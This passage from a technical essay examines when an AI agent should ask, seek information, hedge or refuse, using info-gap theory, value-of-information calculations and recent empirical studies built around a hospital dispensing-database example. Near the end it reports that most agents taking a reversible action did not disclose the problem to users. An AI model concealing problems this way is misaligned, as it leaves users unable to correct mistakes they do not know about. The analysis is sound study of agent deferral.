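| 0 | 0.0074 | 0.16 | 0.57 | fails | Ask |
| −2 | 0.0094 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 1 | Refuse |

At 5 points, the highest probability at which asking still qualifies is about 50 times the highest at which proceeding does. At 7 points, only proceeding qualifies, and only if the mechanism is present in no more than about one installation in 2,000.

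Ben-Haim calls this kind of change a preference reversal. It happens where the two options have the same robustness:

(7.5 − r<sub>c</sub>)/1007.5 = (6.5 − r<sub>c</sub>)/11.5,

which gives a requirement of about 6.49 points. The robustness of both options is then 1/996, the same probability at which asking overtook proceeding in the earlier expected-value calculation. Proceeding looks better at the estimate but loses value quickly as the estimate goes wrong, while asking starts lower and loses value slowly.

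### Setting the requirement

For an AI agent, the developer or the hospital will probably choose r<sub>c</sub>. A stricter standard makes the agent less careful here, because the standard applies to the expected payoff and only the riskiest action has an expected payoff high enough to meet it. If a manager raised the target from 6 to 7 points to get better results, the agent would update every cabinet at once instead of asking.

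A very low requirement also has a drawback. If the requirement is −2 points, refusing is the most robust response because it meets the requirement whatever p is. The agent would therefore refuse, leaving the hospital with an old database.

Ben-Haim advises basing the requirement on what the decision-maker needs. A company's owner may talk about maximizing the life of the firm but be quite satisfied with another 40 years. On this account, choosing the option with the best predicted outcome is a special case in which the requirement equals that prediction. For the dispensing agent, the requirement would then be 7.5 points. Only proceeding would be predicted to meet it, with a robustness of zero.

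The developer can compute the whole table and look for the reversals instead of relying on one number. They could also set a minimum robustness. If the agent may act only when its best option tolerates a p of at least 1%, no option qualifies under a requirement of 7, and the agent can report that the target is unrealistic. But choosing that minimum requires another judgment about how common unlisted mechanisms might be.

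### The maximin dispute

Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, proved that info-gap theory's robustness model is an instance of maximin, the rule that selects the option with the best worst case. Ben-Haim has presented info-gap theory as radically different from existing theories of decision under uncertainty.

The proof changes what counts as a decision. Suppose the agent chooses an action a and a horizon h together, and nature then picks the worst u in U(h). The agent scores h if the action still meets the requirement there, and zero if it doesn't. The maximin score is

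max<sub>a, h</sub> min<sub>u∈U(h)</sub> h · [R(a, u) ≥ r<sub>c</sub>],

where the bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. With 5 points required, asking with a horizon of 0.10 scores 0.10, and with a horizon of 0.13 it scores 0.13. With 0.14 it scores zero, because nature can pick a p at which asking is worth less than 5 points. The best score is therefore the robustness of the most robust action.

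The proof is correct, and Sniedovich (2010) adds in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* that the model is equivalent to an older one, the radius of stability. But info-gap theory can still give different advice from maximin applied to the payoffs, because the score in Sniedovich's version is a horizon rather than a payoff. In the original hospital table, maximin selects refusing, while the info-gap rule selects asking when the requirement is 5 points.

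In a 2012 reply, Ben-Haim distinguishes the uses of worst-case and info-gap analysis. Worst-case analysis is for finding out how bad things can get, which helps when someone can say what the worst case is. When nobody can put a limit on a model's error, it helps to use info-gap analysis to find out how wrong the model can be while the outcome stays acceptable. This seems a fair description of how the uses differ, and it is compatible with the proof. For someone designing an agent, getting good advice from the theory matters much more than whether the theory is new.

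### Searching outward from a poor estimate

Sniedovich's more important objection is that, under severe uncertainty, the estimate is likely to be substantially wrong. The analysis nevertheless starts from it and works outward until the first failure, so it gives no information about values further away. Sniedovich proves that the result stays the same however large the full range of possibilities is, as long as the range extends at least slightly beyond the most robust option's horizon. In the hospital, asking has a robustness of 0.13 whether p could reach 20% or 100%.

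Sniedovich illustrates the dependence on the estimate with a portfolio of two assets and a required value of 10. If the estimated values of the assets are 16 and 14, the most robust portfolio puts 60% of the money in the first asset. If the estimates are both 20, it puts half in each. If the estimates sum to 30, raising the first from 10 to 20 raises the first asset's recommended share from 0% to 100%. It is hard to see why anyone should trust the portfolio without trusting the estimates, and Sniedovich argues that if there is good reason to trust the estimates, the uncertainty was not severe in the first place.

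Searching outward from an estimate can mislead. Suppose the agent estimates that half the cabinets run new firmware, and it has two update scripts. The first works only if the true share is between 40% and 60%, while the second works at every share except those between 45% and 48%. The first has a robustness of 10 percentage points and the second only 2, so an agent following the theory would choose the first. But if the estimate is little more than a guess, the second script looks much safer.

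Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013), in *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory*, reviewed the theory's use in ecology and raised four concerns. Two of them, that the results are sensitive to the initial estimate and that the analysis is local, are Sniedovich's. Another is that analysts choose the shape of the nested sets arbitrarily.

The hospital example has this problem as soon as two quantities are uncertain. With a requirement of 4 points, asking is more robust than the staged trial if only p is uncertain (0.22 against 0.05). The staged trial is more robust if only the probability of the documented fault is uncertain, because it tolerates a rise of 28 percentage points and asking tolerates 25. When both are uncertain, the choice depends on how fast the sets grow in each direction, which the theory does not determine. The staged trial is more robust if the designer lets the fault's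 probability rise more than about 35 times as fast as p.

The remaining concern is that analysts sometimes defend a result by arguing that values near the estimate are more plausible. *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013), on Sniedovich's website, quotes a passage in which Hayes and colleagues consider this incompatible with the theory's core premise. The theory is supposed to work without ranking possibilities by likelihood, but this defense depends on such a ranking.

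Ben-Haim replies that using a model as a starting point does not make the theory local, because the greater the robustness, the further from the model confidence extends. The analyst must judge what counts as large robustness. But to do so, the analyst needs some idea of how far wrong the estimate might be, which is the information the analyst was supposed to lack. For the dispensing agent, a robustness of 0.13 is reassuring only if fewer than 13% of installations like this one have a hidden mechanism.

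The dispute continued in January 2022, when *Review 2-2022* appeared on Sniedovich's website under the heading "The rise and rise of voodoo decision making". It discusses Ben-Haim's chapter in a 2019 textbook on deep uncertainty.

### Robust choices as bets

Ben-Haim also claims that in many situations, though not all, the option that tolerates the most error is also the most likely to meet the requirement, and that the agent can identify it without knowing any probabilities. In such situations, Ben-Haim calls robustness a "proxy for probability".

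The simplest case is a choice between a familiar option with a known result and a promising new one with an uncertain result. The agent can tell which option is at least as likely to succeed as the other by checking whether the known result meets the requirement. If it does, the familiar option is certain to succeed, and if it doesn't, that option is certain to fail, so the new one cannot do worse. Ben-Haim extends the argument to cases where both results are uncertain but the new option's is much more uncertain.

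As evidence, Ben-Haim cites studies of foraging animals and financial markets, where competition should eliminate those who bet badly and robust strategies appear to be widespread. This support is indirect at best, because animals and investors have had many chances to learn which strategies work in their surroundings.

In the hospital example, the claim holds exactly. If 5 points are required, proceeding meets the requirement when p is below 0.0025, and asking meets it when p is below 0.13. Any value of p low enough for proceeding is also low enough for asking, so asking is at least as likely to meet the requirement, whatever probabilities someone gives to the possible values of p.

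This argument works because asking succeeds under every condition in which proceeding does. Neither firmware script succeeds in every case where the other does. The first is more robust, but if every share of new firmware is equally likely, it works 20% of the time and the second works 97% of the time. Similarly, when both p and the fault's probability are uncertain, asking and the staged trial each tolerate some combinations that the other does not.

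Even where the claim holds, it covers only the chance of meeting the requirement, not how badly an option fails. If the developer requires 7 points, proceeding has the best chance because no other option can reach 7, but it is still a terrible choice if the mechanism turns out to be common.

### Testing imported animals

Info-gap theory is closely related to the rules for credal sets. Troffaes and Gosling (2011) demonstrated this in *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, using a problem much like the agent's. Officials must decide how many of 250 imported animals to test for a dangerous disease. Missing an infection loses 10 million units, and destroying a herd after a positive test loses 100,000. Testing 10 animals costs 81,000, and the cost rises steeply with the number tested. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that an animal is infected, although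 it is presumably very small.

For the info-gap analysis, Troffaes and Gosling let the infection probability range from 0 to h and put a cap on the expected loss. These are some of their results:

| Highest acceptable expected loss | Animals to test | Highest infection probability tolerated |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 million | 2 | 0.02% |
| 1 million | 4 | 0.04% |
| 3 million | 10 | 0.15% |
| 4 million | 13 | 0.22% |

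The choice again changes with the requirement. Officials who accept a larger expected loss should test more animals, because a looser cap lets the analysis cover higher infection rates, at which more testing is worthwhile. A Bayesian analysis with an average infection probability of 0.16% also recommended testing 10 animals, with an expected loss of about 3 million. Troffaes and Gosling don't find the agreement surprising, because both analyses assumed a similar degree of uncertainty.

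They then proved that info-gap theory often agrees with maximin expected value, which chooses the option with the lowest worst-case expected loss across a credal set. The two methods choose the same option if the cap equals this lowest worst-case loss for the credal set at a given horizon, and if that loss starts to rise as soon as the horizon grows. Under similar conditions, every info-gap choice is also maximal, meaning that no single rival has a lower expected loss under every distribution in the set. In the animal example, varying the cap recovered all the maximal options.

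The methods can disagree when these conditions fail. If the worst-case loss jumps at some horizon, two options can be equally robust even though one always loses less, and only maximin expected value distinguishes them. If the worst-case loss stays flat over a range of horizons, maximin expected value can rank two options equally even though one option's loss stays flat over a wider range, and only the info-gap rule ranks that option higher.

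The result means that choosing a requirement for the dispensing agent also sets an upper limit on p. Requiring 7 points leads to the same action as maximin expected value with p capped at about 0.05%, while requiring 5 points corresponds to a cap of 13%. A developer who would never claim that hidden mechanisms are rarer than one in 2,000 should not require 7 points.

### When the mechanism is missing

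*Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory* describes info-gap models as suitable even when people cannot identify all potential events, but this is true only in a limited sense, because the nested sets grow along dimensions that someone has already chosen. Hayes and colleagues found that ecologists had used the theory almost exclusively for uncertainty about parameter values and had typically ignored uncertainty about model structure. This criticism is the most serious for an AI, because a missing mechanism is an error of structure.

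Suppose the agent has only its two listed states, so the horizon can widen only the 5% probability of the documented fault. The most robust response is then to proceed if the requirement is above 6.25 points, to ask if it is between 4.5 and 6.25, and to run the staged trial if it is between 0 and 4.5. With 5 points required, the agent asks, which gives the engineer a chance to mention the background process. This protection is luck, because the calculation allows for error in the fault's probability but doesn't include the background process. With 4 points required, the agent runs the trial and may release a wrong dose.

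Adding the mechanism as a catch-all state makes the theory more useful. The agent no longer needs to settle on a probability for the catch-all. The objection about local search is also much weaker, because the expected values fall steadily as p rises, so an option that has failed never becomes acceptable again at a higher p. The estimate still matters at the top of the table. If the agent starts from 1% instead of zero, no option meets a requirement of 7, though asking remains the most robust choice at 5.

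The payoffs are still hard to estimate. In a 2009 exercise that Troffaes and Gosling describe, government experts thought an outbreak of an unknown disease could cost Britain between £0.5 billion and £6 billion. The agent's losses under an unknown mechanism are at least as uncertain. The payoff for asking also holds only if the engineer knows about the mechanism. If the engineer instead reports no problem and the agent proceeds, the robustness of asking at 5 points falls from 0.13 to 0.0015, and the staged trial becomes the most robust choice. The developer could extend the horizon to the payoffs, but would then have to decide how fast each one may vary.

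Whether the theory is a form of maximin makes no difference to any of these calculations.

### Uses in machine learning

Machine learning researchers have made little direct use of info-gap theory, and there seems to be no published test of it as a rule for when an AI agent should ask or refuse. *Evaluation of neural network robust reliability using information-gap theory*, an early application, describes tests of small, conventionally trained neural networks on increasingly uncertain inputs. The network that performed best with low uncertainty was not generally the best with high uncertainty, which is another preference reversal. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on Info-Gap Learning* (2020) also applies the theory to training classifiers.

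Detavernier and De Bock (2025) independently developed a similar approach in *Robustness quantification*, drawing on work on imprecise probabilities. They measure how much a classifier's learned distribution could change before its prediction changed. Their method surrounds the distribution with growing sets of alternatives, as an info-gap analysis does, and needs no estimate of how wrong the distribution is.

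One version mixes the learned distribution with a share ε of any other distribution. Let Δ be the difference between the joint probabilities of the two likeliest classes, where a joint probability is that of the class and the observed features together. The worst mixture puts all of ε on the rival class, so the prediction changes when (1 − ε)Δ = ε, or

ε = Δ / (1 + Δ).

Suppose the dispensing model gives two installations the same 95% probability of being routine. If a fifth of installations share the features of the first, Δ is 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.18 and the robustness is about 0.15. If one in a thousand shares the features of the second, the robustness is about 0.0009. An installation with rare features therefore gets a low robustness even when the model gives it the same probability as a common one.

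This version did not do well in practice. In *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) compared it with six uncertainty measures and with a local version that varies the model's individual parameters. They rejected the least reliable predictions first and measured accuracy on the rest, averaged over all rejection rates. For a simple classifier, the local version was best on 6 of 14 datasets, while the most successful uncertainty measures were each best on 3. With only 50 training examples and a fifth of the feature values corrupted, it was best on 9. But on a dataset of heart scans, without the small training set or the corruption, it scored 0.892 against 0.951 for the best uncertainty measure.

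These results are encouraging for abstention when data are scarce or have shifted. They also ease the worry about arbitrary sets a little, because sets of other shapes gave competitive results in *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026). However, all the alternative distributions cover the same classes as the original, so none includes a class that the model lacks.

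Other researchers apply the idea to design. *Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin, 2023) looks for solutions that stay above a threshold when the data shift by an unspecified amount. *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization* (Kinnunen, Mikkola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cake recipe that professionals develop with accurate scales and home cooks follow less exactly. Its method finds the recipe that tolerates the largest errors in its ingredients while still producing a good enough cake. This applies the info-gap robustness function to the inputs. Sniedovich's objection has little force here because the home cooks' errors are departures from a recipe that professionals have tested.

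## When an AI should seek information

Most of the rules so far favoured asking the hospital's engineer, on the optimistic assumption that the engineer always knows the installation's state.

### The value of information

The value of information is the rise in expected payoff that comes from learning something before acting, an idea Ronald Howard developed in 1966. If y is the answer to a question and u(a) the payoff of action a, the value of the answer is

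V = Σ<sub>y</sub> P(y) · max<sub>a</sub> E[u(a) | y] − max<sub>a</sub> E[u(a)].

The sum on the left is the expected payoff if the agent hears the answer and then takes the best action. The term on the right is the highest expected payoff it can get without the answer. V is never negative, because the agent can ignore the answer, but V doesn't include any drawbacks of asking.

In the two-state model, an agent that knew the state would update every cabinet in a routine installation (10 points) and run the staged trial if there was a documented fault (0 points), for an average of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5 points. Without knowing the state, the agent proceeds and expects 7.5 points. Perfect information is therefore worth 2 points, which equals the expected regret of proceeding. This is too little to justify asking when asking deducts 3 points. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses expected regret to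 model when people ask a clarifying question and when they act without asking.

Now give the unlisted mechanism a probability p. An informed agent would refuse in that state and lose 2 points, while an agent that proceeds loses 1,000. For an agent that would otherwise proceed, the answer is worth

[9.5(1 − p) − 2p] − [7.5(1 − p) − 1000p] = 2 + 996p.

The answer is worth the 3 points deducted for asking once p reaches 1/996, the same threshold as before. If p is 1%, the answer is worth about 12 points, four times the deduction, but its value in the two-state model is still 2. Leaving a danger out of the model therefore also makes the question that would reveal it seem less valuable than it is.

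An agent that did include the mechanism would gain less from asking, because it would have a better fallback. Once p is above about 0.19%, the staged trial beats proceeding. At 1%, getting the engineer's answer is worth about 4 points more than running the trial without it, which narrowly justifies asking.

### An engineer who doesn't know

Suppose the engineer can recognise the documented fault but has never heard of the process that copies dose limits. In the unlisted state, the engineer says "go ahead", the agent updates every cabinet, and asking yields −1003 instead of −5. The expected value of asking becomes 6.5(1 − p) − 1003p, which is 1 + 2p points below that of proceeding without asking, so asking this engineer is worse at every p. Asking deducts 3 points, while the answer about the fault is worth at most 2 and gives the agent no protection against the copying process.

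An agent can also allow for the chance that the engineer doesn't know the answer. In the next table, p is 1%, and the engineer always recognises the fault but only sometimes recognises the mechanism. After the reply, the agent revises its probabilities and takes the best action.

| Engineer's chance of recognising the mechanism | Value of the answer (points) | Best action after "go ahead" |
|---:|---:|---|
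| 100% | 4.0 | Full update |
| 90% | 3.0 | Full update |
| 70% | 1.0 | Full update |
| 50% | 0.1 | Staged trial |
| 0% | 0 | Staged trial |

Asking the engineer is worthwhile only if the engineer is at least about 90% likely to recognise the mechanism. If the likelihood is 50%, the mechanism still has a probability of about 0.5% after the engineer says "go ahead". That is too high for a full update, so the agent would run the staged trial. It would also do so if the engineer reported the documented fault. Only a warning about the mechanism would change what it does. The chance of such a warning is 1 in 200, and it would save 28 points, so the answer is worth 0.14 points.

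Asking helps only if the adviser knows something the agent doesn't and some possible answer would change the agent's action. The standard theory of deferring to experts, as Lin and colleagues describe it, implies the same thing. A system should defer when its own expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus the cost of the query. These aren't necessarily the cases where the system is most uncertain.

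Some agents rely too much on the tools they consult. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) gave small language models a tool that classifies items in a network. Models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters agreed with the tool at least 96% of the time. On networks where linked items tend to share a label, the larger model could have reached 81% accuracy by using the neighbours' labels, compared with 71% for the tool. Current agents are far more capable, but the result shows how an agent can follow a tool and disregard better information it already had.

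### Bits and points

Some researchers choose questions by how much uncertainty the answer would remove. Lin and colleagues describe a rule from Deng and colleagues that picks the question with the highest expected information gain about what the user wants, and asks it only if the gain outweighs the burden of the interaction. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* similarly trains agents by rewarding questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal and make later tool use more reliable.

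Information gain can be misleading when some mistakes are much worse than others. Let p be 0.5% in the hospital, and suppose the agent can find out either whether the documented fault is present or whether the mechanism is present. Learning about the fault would remove about 0.29 bits of uncertainty but is worth nothing, since the agent would run the staged trial either way. Learning about the mechanism would remove only 0.05 bits, but it is worth 1.9 points because it would let the agent choose between making the full update and refusing.

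An agent should ask more readily when a mistake could do more damage, but in practice agents seem to respond only weakly to the possible damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five widely used agent configurations on 69 families of software operations tasks based on real incidents. The tests varied how clear the request was, how clearly it identified the target, and what it said about the possible extent of the damage. Ambiguity about the target was the main cause of actions on the wrong target, while cues about the damage had only a weak effect.

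### Guarantees from asking for help

Ideally, an agent would ask for help often at first and less as it learned, without ever causing a disaster. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves when this is possible.

In their model, an agent faces T inputs in turn. For each one it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ<sub>t</sub> is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the overall chance of avoiding it. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's:

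R<sub>T</sub> = ∏<sub>t</sub> μ<sub>t</sub>(mentor's action) − ∏<sub>t</sub> μ<sub>t</sub>(agent's action).

The agent never sees these payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

Plaut and colleagues first show that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case expected regret tends to 1, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. For example, suppose a million inputs fall into 10,000 groups, there are two possible actions, and an answer about one group gives no information about the others. An agent that asks about only a few groups has to guess in the rest, and about half its guesses will be wrong. In their construction, the average chance that a wrong guess causes a catastrophe can be 1 in 40,000. But after half a million wrong guesses, the chance of having avoided catastrophe is only about 4 in a million.

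The agent can do much better under two further assumptions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy from a class that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn.
- What the mentor would do for one input is almost as safe for a similar input. The difference in payoff is at most L times the distance between the inputs, for some constant L.

Plaut and colleagues call the second assumption local generalization. Their algorithm mostly follows policies that have matched the mentor's past answers. It asks the mentor occasionally at random, and also when it is about to take an action that the mentor has never chosen for an input close to the current one.

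When n numbers describe each input, the bound on regret over T steps shrinks like T<sup>−1/(2n+1)</sup> log T, and the bound on the number of questions grows like T<sup>(4n+1)/(4n+2)</sup> log T. As T grows, the total chance of catastrophe therefore approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question approaches zero.

These bounds can fall very slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, halving the bound on the share of steps on which the algorithm asks a question takes 64 times as many steps when n is 1, and about 4 trillion times as many when n is 10. The algorithm may do better than its bounds, but the bounds offer little practical reassurance for inputs as complicated as a hospital database.

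Local generalization is also doubtful in the hospital. Two installations may look alike to the agent although only one has a process that copies dose limits. The engineer's approval of a full update in the installation without that process would then be a dangerous guide to the one with it. If the engineer would also have gone ahead, low regret does not imply safety, because regret measures only how much worse the agent does than its mentor. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications without one.

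*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, a follow-up by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), covers environments in which an action can permanently change later situations. With its algorithm, regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps. The algorithm still depends on a mentor and on transferring knowledge between similar states.

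### Deferring to a human's preferences

An agent may also be unsure what its user wants. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models this as a signalling game, in which a player with private information sends a message to another player. The human sends a set of preferences between options, and a robot uses them to estimate the human's utilities, which it tries to maximize. The robot can carry out a new action, do nothing, or defer to the human, who then approves the action or switches the robot off.

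Let m be the robot's average estimate of how much better the action is than doing nothing, and s the standard deviation of that estimate. The human judges the difference with a random error of standard deviation v. In the version with normally distributed estimates and errors, the formula for the expected gain from deferring simplifies to

D = m Φ(m/τ) + (s²/τ) φ(m/τ), where τ = √(s² + v²).

Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density functions of the standard normal distribution. Acting gains m and doing nothing gains 0, so the robot should defer when D is at least as large as both.

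If m is 1 and s is 2, deferring gains 1.40 when the human makes no errors, compared with 1 for acting. The human will block the action in the cases where it would do harm. With v at 2, deferring still gains 1.17, but with v at 4 it gains only 0.94, so the robot should act. The general results are as follows:

| Human's judgment | Robot's estimate | If deferring is free | If deferring has a cost |
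|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | Certain | Deferring ties for best | Never defer |
| No errors | Uncertain | Always defer | Defer if the gain covers the cost |
| Some errors | Certain | Never defer | Never defer |
| Some errors | Uncertain | Defer if D is at least m and 0 | Defer if D exceeds both by at least the cost |

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred, while robots that represented their uncertainty sometimes did. They conclude that designers should not build assistants that estimate human preferences without measuring uncertainty.

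This is a good argument for uncertainty about preferences, but the hospital's problem is different because the pharmacist clearly doesn't want wrong doses. In the game, a human who makes no errors knows how good the proposed action is, but the pharmacist and the engineer may not know this. The human's errors in this version of the game are also random, while an engineer who has never heard of the copying process would approve the update every time.

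### What coding agents gain by asking

Researchers usually study clarification by deleting part of a task's instructions and letting the agent ask for it. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) did this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix. They compared a single agent that could ask questions with a system that separated detecting missing information from writing code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the single agent solved 61.2% of the tasks and the divided system solved 69.4%.

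*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog article that summarizes the study, reports that the same model solved 54.8% of the tasks when it couldn't ask and 70.4% with full instructions. The divided system therefore recovered nearly all of the loss. It asked on 68.8% of the tasks, and the figures imply that asking raised the success rate on those tasks from about 44% to 66%. On the rest, it solved 76.9% without asking, compared with 77.6% for the agent that couldn't ask, so the divided system was mostly right not to ask.

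Asking more questions didn't lead to more solved tasks. Claude and another model, Kimi K2.6, both solved 69.4% overall, but Kimi asked questions on 87% of the tasks and averaged 8.7 questions on each of those, compared with about 3 for Claude.

These results show that agents can learn a lot by asking someone who has the answer. The missing details in this kind of test exist because researchers removed them, so the tests provide little evidence about asking an adviser who doesn't know. In the hospital case, the agent also has a useful clue, the unexplained process, but it is in the database, not in the wording of the request.

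### Asking before commitment

The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. Lin and colleagues argue that deferring is most valuable before an agent commits itself, and may become less valuable as side effects accumulate. Waiting to defer can reveal whether the agent needs help, but the agent may do something irreversible in the meantime. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that an early irreversible action limits which corrections are possible later.

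Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this. They took 84 task variants with missing information and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions. The agents couldn't ask, so the experiment isolated the effect of timing. In all, it used four models and more than 6,000 runs. Some of the results for two sets of tasks appear below, as the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded:

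| Tasks | Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Supplied from the start |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tool use (MCP-Atlas) | Goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Tool use (MCP-Atlas) | Input data | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Code repair (SWE-Bench Pro) | Goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Code repair (SWE-Bench Pro) | Input data | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

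In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal early was nearly as good as knowing it from the start, but learning it halfway through barely helped. In code repair, even very late answers were better than none. The abstract therefore goes too far in claiming that answers after the midpoint leave agents worse off than never asking. The samples were also small, with 18 to 28 combinations of model and task for each of these results.

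Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a bound,

V(t) ≤ V(0) · (1 − C(t)),

where C(t) is the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depend on the missing information. They reason that the agent can't undo those actions. But a programmer can usually rewrite code, which may be why late answers still helped there. For an agent's own decisions, it seems better to count only commitments that are hard to reverse.

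Suppose the hospital agent updates the cabinets one by one and learns nothing on the way, and that the possible gains from an answer are spread evenly among the cabinets. If p is 0.2%, the engineer's answer is worth about 4 points to an agent that would otherwise proceed. After a quarter of the cabinets, it is worth only 3 points, which equals the penalty for asking. Beyond that, the agent's expected score is higher if it carries on without asking, even though the remaining cabinets are just as dangerous as before. An agent that waits for a clear sign of trouble may therefore wait until asking is no longer worthwhile.

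In a separate test, models that could choose when to ask questions seldom asked early. Across 100 sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a session, and Claude asked its first halfway through. These models are no longer current, and newer ones may ask at better times.

### Asking, looking up and testing

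Asking the user is best for finding out what they want. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* prompts the agent to consider whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid way of filling the gaps in a request. In the hospital case, though, the doubt is about the installation rather than what the user wants.

Kirchhof and colleagues recommend clarifying questions for incomplete requests and retrieval, meaning a search of documents or databases, for missing knowledge. Lin and colleagues point out that neither can replace the other. A search can't reveal an intention that the user never stated, and asking users for facts they don't know wastes their time. For the dispensing agent, the options differ in what they could reveal:

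| Way of finding out | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the pharmacist | Whether some cabinets must stay unchanged today | The pharmacist may not know how the database works |
| Ask the engineer | What the background process is for | The engineer may not know about it |
| Search the vendor's records | Signs of the documented fault | They may not mention software that hospital staff wrote |
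| Read the process's settings | Which tables it uses and where it sends data | The agent may lack permission to read them |
| Run the update on a copy | Duplicated records or a failed process | The copy may not include the cabinets |

Evaluations should also give credit for the last three. *AM-Bench* (2026) counts only explicit requests to a user or controller as clarification, so it would not count an agent resolving its doubts by reading the process's settings. This rule is reasonable for measuring how often agents ask, but it would not work well for measuring whether they seek information.

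*CASEL* (2026) combines several of these options in one rule. The agent first asks for clarification if one score exceeds a threshold, then verifies if another score is too high and it can refresh its information. Otherwise it compares the remaining options using an estimate of risk, which is the probability of an error multiplied by its severity. The rule permits a sandbox, an isolated place to try an action, only for reversible changes or tools that offer a dry run. Part of the severity score comes from fixed facts about each tool, such as whether it can write data and how sensitive the data are. This helps guard against possibilities the agent has not modelled, because the dispensing tool could get a high severity score even if the agent had never thought of wrong doses.

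Tests with a small point penalty can also reveal problems the agent wasn't looking for. In the two-state model, learning whether the documented fault is present is worth up to 2 points. An agent using this model will therefore run the update on a copy if doing so reveals the fault for a 1-point penalty, even though it would not ask the engineer for a 3-point penalty. While running the test, it might notice the background process failing. But if the copy leaves out the cabinets, the test can pass while the update is still dangerous.

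## When an AI should hedge or refuse

If the hospital's engineer has never heard of the process that copies dose limits, asking is no longer worthwhile, and the agent must choose among a full update, a staged trial and refusal. If p is the probability of the unlisted mechanism, the expected values are 7.5 − 1007.5p for the full update, 5.7 − 35.7p for the staged trial and −2 for refusal. The full update is best when p is below about 0.0019, the staged trial is best from there to about 0.216, and refusal is best above that.

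Refusing is the best option at high values of p because the hospital can manage for another day with an old database. Many tasks have no such safe default, and the ranking of the options changes quickly when inaction does harm.

### When inaction does harm

Suppose the update also corrects the dose limit for one patient, who will otherwise get a wrong dose tonight, and that the wrong dose loses 100 points. Refusing now scores −102 in every state. The scores for a full update don't change, because it corrects the dose in both listed states and the −1000 under the unlisted mechanism already includes this patient.

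The staged trial's score depends on which cabinet the agent updates first. If that cabinet is on the patient's own ward, the trial corrects the dose when the installation is routine, but not in the other two states, where the agent rolls the database back. If the agent starts with any other cabinet, the trial comes too late for the patient in all three states.

| Situation | Full update is best | Staged trial is best | Refusing is best |
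|---|---|---|---|
| No patient depends on the update | p below 0.19% | 0.19% to 21.6% | above 21.6% |
| Trial on the patient's ward | p below 0.78% | 0.78% to 79% | above 79% |
| Trial in another cabinet | p below 10.5% | 10.5% to 21.6% | above 21.6% |

With the trial on the patient's ward, refusing makes sense only if the agent is almost 80% sure that the mechanism is present. With the trial elsewhere, the patient's wrong dose counts equally against the trial and refusal, so the boundary between those two stays at 21.6%. But the agent should now make the full update even at a 10% chance of wrong doses throughout the hospital. (Maximin would refuse in all three situations.)

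The 10% figure follows from the points, but no sensible hospital would accept it. A nurse would set the patient's dose by hand. If doing so loses 10 points instead of 100, the full update is best only when p is below 1.2%. Here, finding a tolerable fallback changes the agent's choice more than a better estimate of p would.

Reversibility also matters. In the original table, the trial is worse than refusing under the unlisted mechanism only because a rollback can't recall a dose that a cabinet has released. If staff emptied the trial cabinet first, the trial could lose at most 2 points, and it would do at least as well as refusing in every state, whatever p is. This argument is attractive for mechanisms the agent hasn't thought of because it needs no estimate of their probability, but it does need a barrier that contains them. If the process copied dose limits from the trial cabinet to the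 others, emptying one cabinet would not help.

### Whether agents notice reversibility

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian contrast agents with chatbots, whose mistakes a user can usually read and discard before anything changes. In *AgentAbstain*, agents were no more careful when a task involved changing something. Liu and colleagues found that models abstained correctly on 58.5% of the tasks that called for a change and on 61.8% of those that called only for a report. This comparison mixes reversible changes with irreversible ones, though, so it is weak evidence about the effect of reversibility.

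*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested reversibility more directly by repeating some of its tasks with an action that could be undone. When the action was reversible, four of the 13 agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often in one condition, and three acted 29 to 38 points more often in another. Some agents therefore treat a reversible action as safer, which is reasonable.

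But in one condition, 11 of the 12 agents that took the reversible action disclosed the problem in at most half of the runs in which they acted. Users can't reverse a mistake they don't know about, so an agent that takes a reversible action without telling the user has hedged much less than it could have.

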